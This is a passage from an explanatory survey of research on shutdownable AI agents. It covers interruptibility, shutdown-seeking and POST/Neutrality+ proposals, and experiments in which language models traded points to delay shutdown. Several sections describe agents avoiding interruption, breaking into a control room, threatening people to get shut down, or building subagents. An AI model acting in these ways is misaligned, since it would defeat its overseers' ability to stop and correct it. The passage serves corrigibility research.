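How the compensation is calculated also matters. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) examines a naive version that gives the agent the reward it would have expected after reaching the state where someone can press the button. The agent may still prefer a route that avoids this state, for example because it can put the button's hardware to better use. The paper suggests basing the compensation on what the agent would expect if it avoided shutdown altogether. *Human Control* (2023) proves that indifference gives a weak form of obedience under certain conditions.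 The human must stay vigilant and remain able to shut down any subagents, the agent must treat every instruction as possible, and caution must have no downside. The subagent condition assumes away the heavy machinery problem.

### Interruptions that the agent doesn't learn from

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) studies an operator who repeatedly stops a learning agent and then lets it resume. In one example, a warehouse robot earns 0.6 for sorting boxes inside and 1 for the more important job of carrying in a box from outside. It rains half the time, and the operator then switches the robot off and carries it indoors to protect it, which gives the robot a reward of 0. Carrying boxes therefore earns only 0.5 on average, less than sorting, so the robot learns to stay inside.

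"Safely Interruptible Agents" treats an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's policy rather than an event in the environment. When the operator interrupts, the agent follows a substitute policy, such as stopping or moving away from a cliff. The aim is for the agent to learn what would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again.

Whether this works depends on how the agent learns. After each step, two standard algorithms move their estimates towards different targets:

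$$\begin{aligned}\text{Q-learning:}\quad & r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(x',a')\\ \text{Sarsa:}\quad & r+\gamma\,Q(x',a_{\text{next}})\end{aligned}$$

Here $Q(x',a')$ is the estimated value of taking action $a'$ in the next state $x'$, and $a_{\text{next}}$ is the action the agent actually takes there. Q-learning updates using the value of the best action, even when the operator forces the agent to take a different one. Sarsa updates using the forced action, so the agent learns to avoid states where interruptions are common.

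In one of Orseau and Armstrong's examples, with $\gamma=0.5$, the agent can earn 0.9 at every step in a state without interruptions, for a total of 1.8. It can instead earn 1 at every step, for a total of 2, by visiting a second state where the operator may force an action that earns nothing. If interruptions succeed there at least half the time, the second option is worth at most 1.75. Sarsa therefore settles on the first option, while Q-learning still chooses the second. Sarsa becomes safe to interrupt if its target uses an action drawn from the agent's own policy instead of the forced one.

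These results concern the long run, and the agent has to keep exploring despite the interruptions, so some presses must fail, although failures become rarer over time. Orseau and Armstrong also prove a version for an idealised agent that can learn any deterministic computable environment. There, a press takes effect at step $t$ with probability at most $1-1/\ln(t+1)$, which is about 86% at step 1,000 and 93% at step 1,000,000. They offer this agent as a counterexample to the worry that any sufficiently intelligent agent would resist interruption.

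The main objection is that an agent can't prepare for interruptions it ignores. If an operator switches a robot off at 2 a.m. every night, the robot should put down what it is carrying beforehand. Orseau and Armstrong acknowledge this and say scheduled interruptions may need a completely different solution. Their framework also places the interruption inside the agent, whereas a real button is part of the world. A capable planner might learn about the button from its other observations and include it in its plans.

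### Agents that want to be shut down

*Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein and Robinson, 2024) proposes making shutdown the agent's final goal. In the inequality, this means setting $s$ above every possible $V$ and relying on $k$ to stop the agent from shutting down immediately. The operator promises to press the button when the agent has finished some useful work. If doing the work lowers the agent's return by 0.1 and breaking into the control room would lower it by 0.4, the agent does the work.

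If the agent later becomes skilled enough to break in at a cost of 0.05, it breaks in and switches itself off. The designers lose its work, but the agent does no harm after escaping their control. Goldstein and Robinson call this a "tripwire" for dangerous capabilities. Martin, Everitt and Hutter had a similar idea, based on their result that negative rewards make an agent seek its own death.

Soares and colleagues had already raised the main objection. An agent that wants to be shut down but can't reach the button may deliberately do harm to make people press it. The more promptly operators respond to bad behaviour, the better this works. If a threat reduces the agent's reward by 0.05 and always leads to shutdown, the agent loses less reward by threatening than by doing the work.

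Goldstein and Robinson reply that the problem is not so serious, and that an agent able to escape control would shut itself down instead of harming anyone. Their reply is convincing for an agent that can reach its own shutdown button, but weaker for one that can't reach it and can still hurt or frighten people. A designer would therefore have to make pressing the button easier than making a credible threat.

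Researchers disagree about whether an agent should avoid causing its own shutdown. Thornley includes this requirement in his definition of the problem, but Thorstad drops it, arguing that an agent whose actions would lead to catastrophe may be right to encourage people to stop it.

### Agents with no preference about when they stop

*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes an agent that never compares $V$ with $s$. The agent should have preferences only between trajectories of the same length, where a *trajectory* is everything that happens until the agent shuts down. Thornley calls this condition "Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories" (POST). Lacking a preference between two options means choosing between them at random.

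This differs from ordinary indifference. Suppose a short trajectory yields 2 coins and two long ones yield 4 and 5. The agent prefers 5 coins to 4 because those trajectories are equally long, but it has no preference between the short trajectory and either long one. If it were indifferent in the usual sense between the short trajectory and the 4-coin one, it would have to prefer the 5-coin trajectory to the short one, and it might then give something up to delay shutdown.

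In practice, an agent rarely chooses its own lifespan outright. It chooses between actions that make different lifespans more or less likely. Thornley proves that POST and some further conditions imply *Neutrality+*. If actions $X$ and $Y$ give positive probability to the same finite set $L$ of lengths, the agent chooses $X$ whenever

$$\sum_{\ell\in L}u_\ell(X)\;>\;\sum_{\ell\in L}u_\ell(Y)$$

where $u_\ell(X)$ is the expected utility of $X$ given that the trajectory has length $\ell$. The probabilities of the lengths don't appear, so the agent gains nothing by changing them.

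Suppose an agent has a 65% chance of being shut down early, with its work scoring 3, and a 35% chance of being shut down late, with its work scoring 9. Its expected score is 5.1. It can spend time reducing the chance of early shutdown to 25%, but its work would then score only 1 or 7. This raises the expected score to 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 7 = 5.5, so an ordinary maximiser interferes. An agent that satisfies Neutrality+ compares the unweighted totals, 1 + 7 = 8 with interference and 3 + 9 = 12 without, so it doesn't interfere.

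Thorstad's main objection is that this makes agents perform worse. In one of his examples, a game lasts two steps unless the agent presses a button that adds three more. An ordinary learner presses the button whenever the longer game offers more coins, but an agent that satisfies POST presses it only half the time. If the short game offers 1 coin and the long one 100, the ordinary learner collects 100 and the POST agent averages 50.5. Thorstad compares the POST agent to someone who refuses to pay taxes because, whether or not they go to jail, they would be richer for not having paid. That person overlooks that paying affects whether they go to jail.

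This drawback can also arise in uncertain environments. Suppose running out of power counts as shutdown, and a delivery robot makes one delivery an hour. Without recharging, it has a 95% chance of stopping after 5 hours and a 5% chance of lasting 10. Spending an hour recharging reverses these chances and raises the expected number of deliveries from 5.25 to 8.75. But for either lifespan, recharging means one fewer delivery, so an agent that satisfies Neutrality+ doesn't recharge. To avoid this, a designer would have to define shutdown so that it excludes a flat battery.

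In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) accept that the total number of coins is closer to what people normally mean by usefulness. They don't train for it, because an agent would have to prefer longer trajectories to score well, and such agents may resist shutdown. Thornley argues that agents can satisfy the condition and still be useful in the ordinary sense, but Cullen and colleagues have not yet tested this.

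This training may also be no easier than giving an agent the right goals in the first place. If so, it can't serve as a backup for when the goals turn out wrong. Thornley answers that a trainer can easily observe how long a trajectory was, so the reward will be accurate, and that a simple condition is more likely to carry over to new situations.

Subagents remain a problem. The reply to a reader's question about them was that POST alone doesn't guarantee an agent won't build subagents, since it would if they helped enough at every trajectory length. According to the same reply, exact copies would share the agent's neutrality, and an agent wouldn't give anything up to hide its subagents in order to avoid an early shutdown, so people would probably notice them.

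### Training agents to be neutral

Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, introduced a reward designed to produce such agents, in a paper that appeared in a journal in 2025. The agent plays the same small game many times without remembering earlier rounds. If it collects coins worth $c$ in round $i$, its reward is

$$\lambda^{\,a-\frac{i-1}{n}}\cdot\frac{c}{m}$$

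Here $\lambda$ is a number between 0 and 1, $a$ is how often the agent has already chosen the same trajectory length, $n$ is the number of available lengths, and $m$ is the most it could have collected at that length. With $\lambda=0.9$ and two lengths, an agent that chose the short game in the first two rounds has its third reward multiplied by 0.9 if it chooses the short game again and by 1.11 if it switches. The agent can't remember its choices, so it can't alternate, and its best strategy is to choose at random. Dividing by $m$ removes the advantage of longer games that contain more coins.

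The 2025 experiment used a simple learner that stored its policy in a table and trained on a single *gridworld*, a small board where the agent moves from square to square. The agent learned to choose randomly between lengths and to collect coins effectively at each length. This showed that the reward could work, but not that the behaviour would carry over to new situations.

Cullen and colleagues trained neural networks on 976 gridworlds, including rotated and reflected copies, and tested them on 200 with unseen designs. Each gridworld contained coins and a button that delayed shutdown. The experiment measured *neutrality*, the entropy of the agent's choice of episode length, and *usefulness*, the share of the available coins that the agent collects, given the length it chose. With two possible lengths, neutrality is 1 if the agent chooses them equally often and 0 if it always chooses the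 same one. The results below, from the October 2026 update of *Towards shutdownable agents*, are averages over five training runs with each of two standard algorithms, PPO and A2C.

| Algorithm and reward | Neutrality | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, ordinary reward | 0.00 | 0.67 |
| PPO, length-neutral reward | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| A2C, ordinary reward | 0.00 | 0.64 |
| A2C, length-neutral reward | 0.77 | 0.74 |

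For comparison, an agent that chooses one of two lengths 80% of the time has a neutrality of 0.72. The gain in usefulness surprised the researchers, who suspect that random choice kept the agents from memorising the training boards. By Thorstad's standard, this gain doesn't resolve the objection about performance, because the usefulness measure leaves out the coins an agent misses by choosing a shorter game.

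The April version of the paper also reported a neutrality of 0.96 for a language model, but the October update found that the order of the answer options had partly caused the language-model results. The team repeated the experiment with larger models and shuffled options. They fine-tuned four models on 2,048 prompts that offered a choice of shutdown times and levels of effort, such as a report scoring 5 after 50,000 steps or 9 after 100,000. On 500 new prompts, neutrality was between 0.65 and 0.88, compared with at most 0.06 with an ordinary reward. Even a perfectly random model would score only about 0.90, because the test samples eight answers per prompt. Usefulness stayed at 0.99 or above.

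A harder test used prompts like the earlier example, where interfering raises the expected score from 5.1 to 5.5 but lowers the score for any given shutdown time. The training prompts included no uncertain outcomes of this kind. The table gives the share of answers that gave up points to delay shutdown. The last two columns come from a follow-up test where interfering raised the expected score by at most 0.6 points.

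| Model | Main test, ordinary reward | Main test, length-neutral reward | Small gain, ordinary reward | Small gain, length-neutral reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 87% | 68% | 71% | 45% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 98% | 93% | 91% | 73% |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 86% | 66% | 76% | 48% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 94% | 75% | 93% | 71% |

The training moved every model in the intended direction, but all four still paid to delay shutdown at least about two-thirds of the time on the main test. The team added the follow-up test after noticing that the training had the most effect when the gain was small, so the bigger drops on that test are less surprising.

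Two results suggest that the training did not simply make the models more random. Randomness would have moved their answers towards 50%, but two models fell below that on the follow-up test. The models also still made sensible choices in control tests. They influenced shutdown in 95% to 100% of answers when this improved the score for at least one shutdown time and lowered it for none, but in only 3% to 8% when it lowered both the expected score and the score at each shutdown time. They almost never accepted a lower score to bring shutdown forward.

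All of these models chose from written options and had no real means of delaying a shutdown. The team plans to test agents that operate computers and browse websites. These agents would have to find a way to interfere with a shutdown before they could decline to use it.
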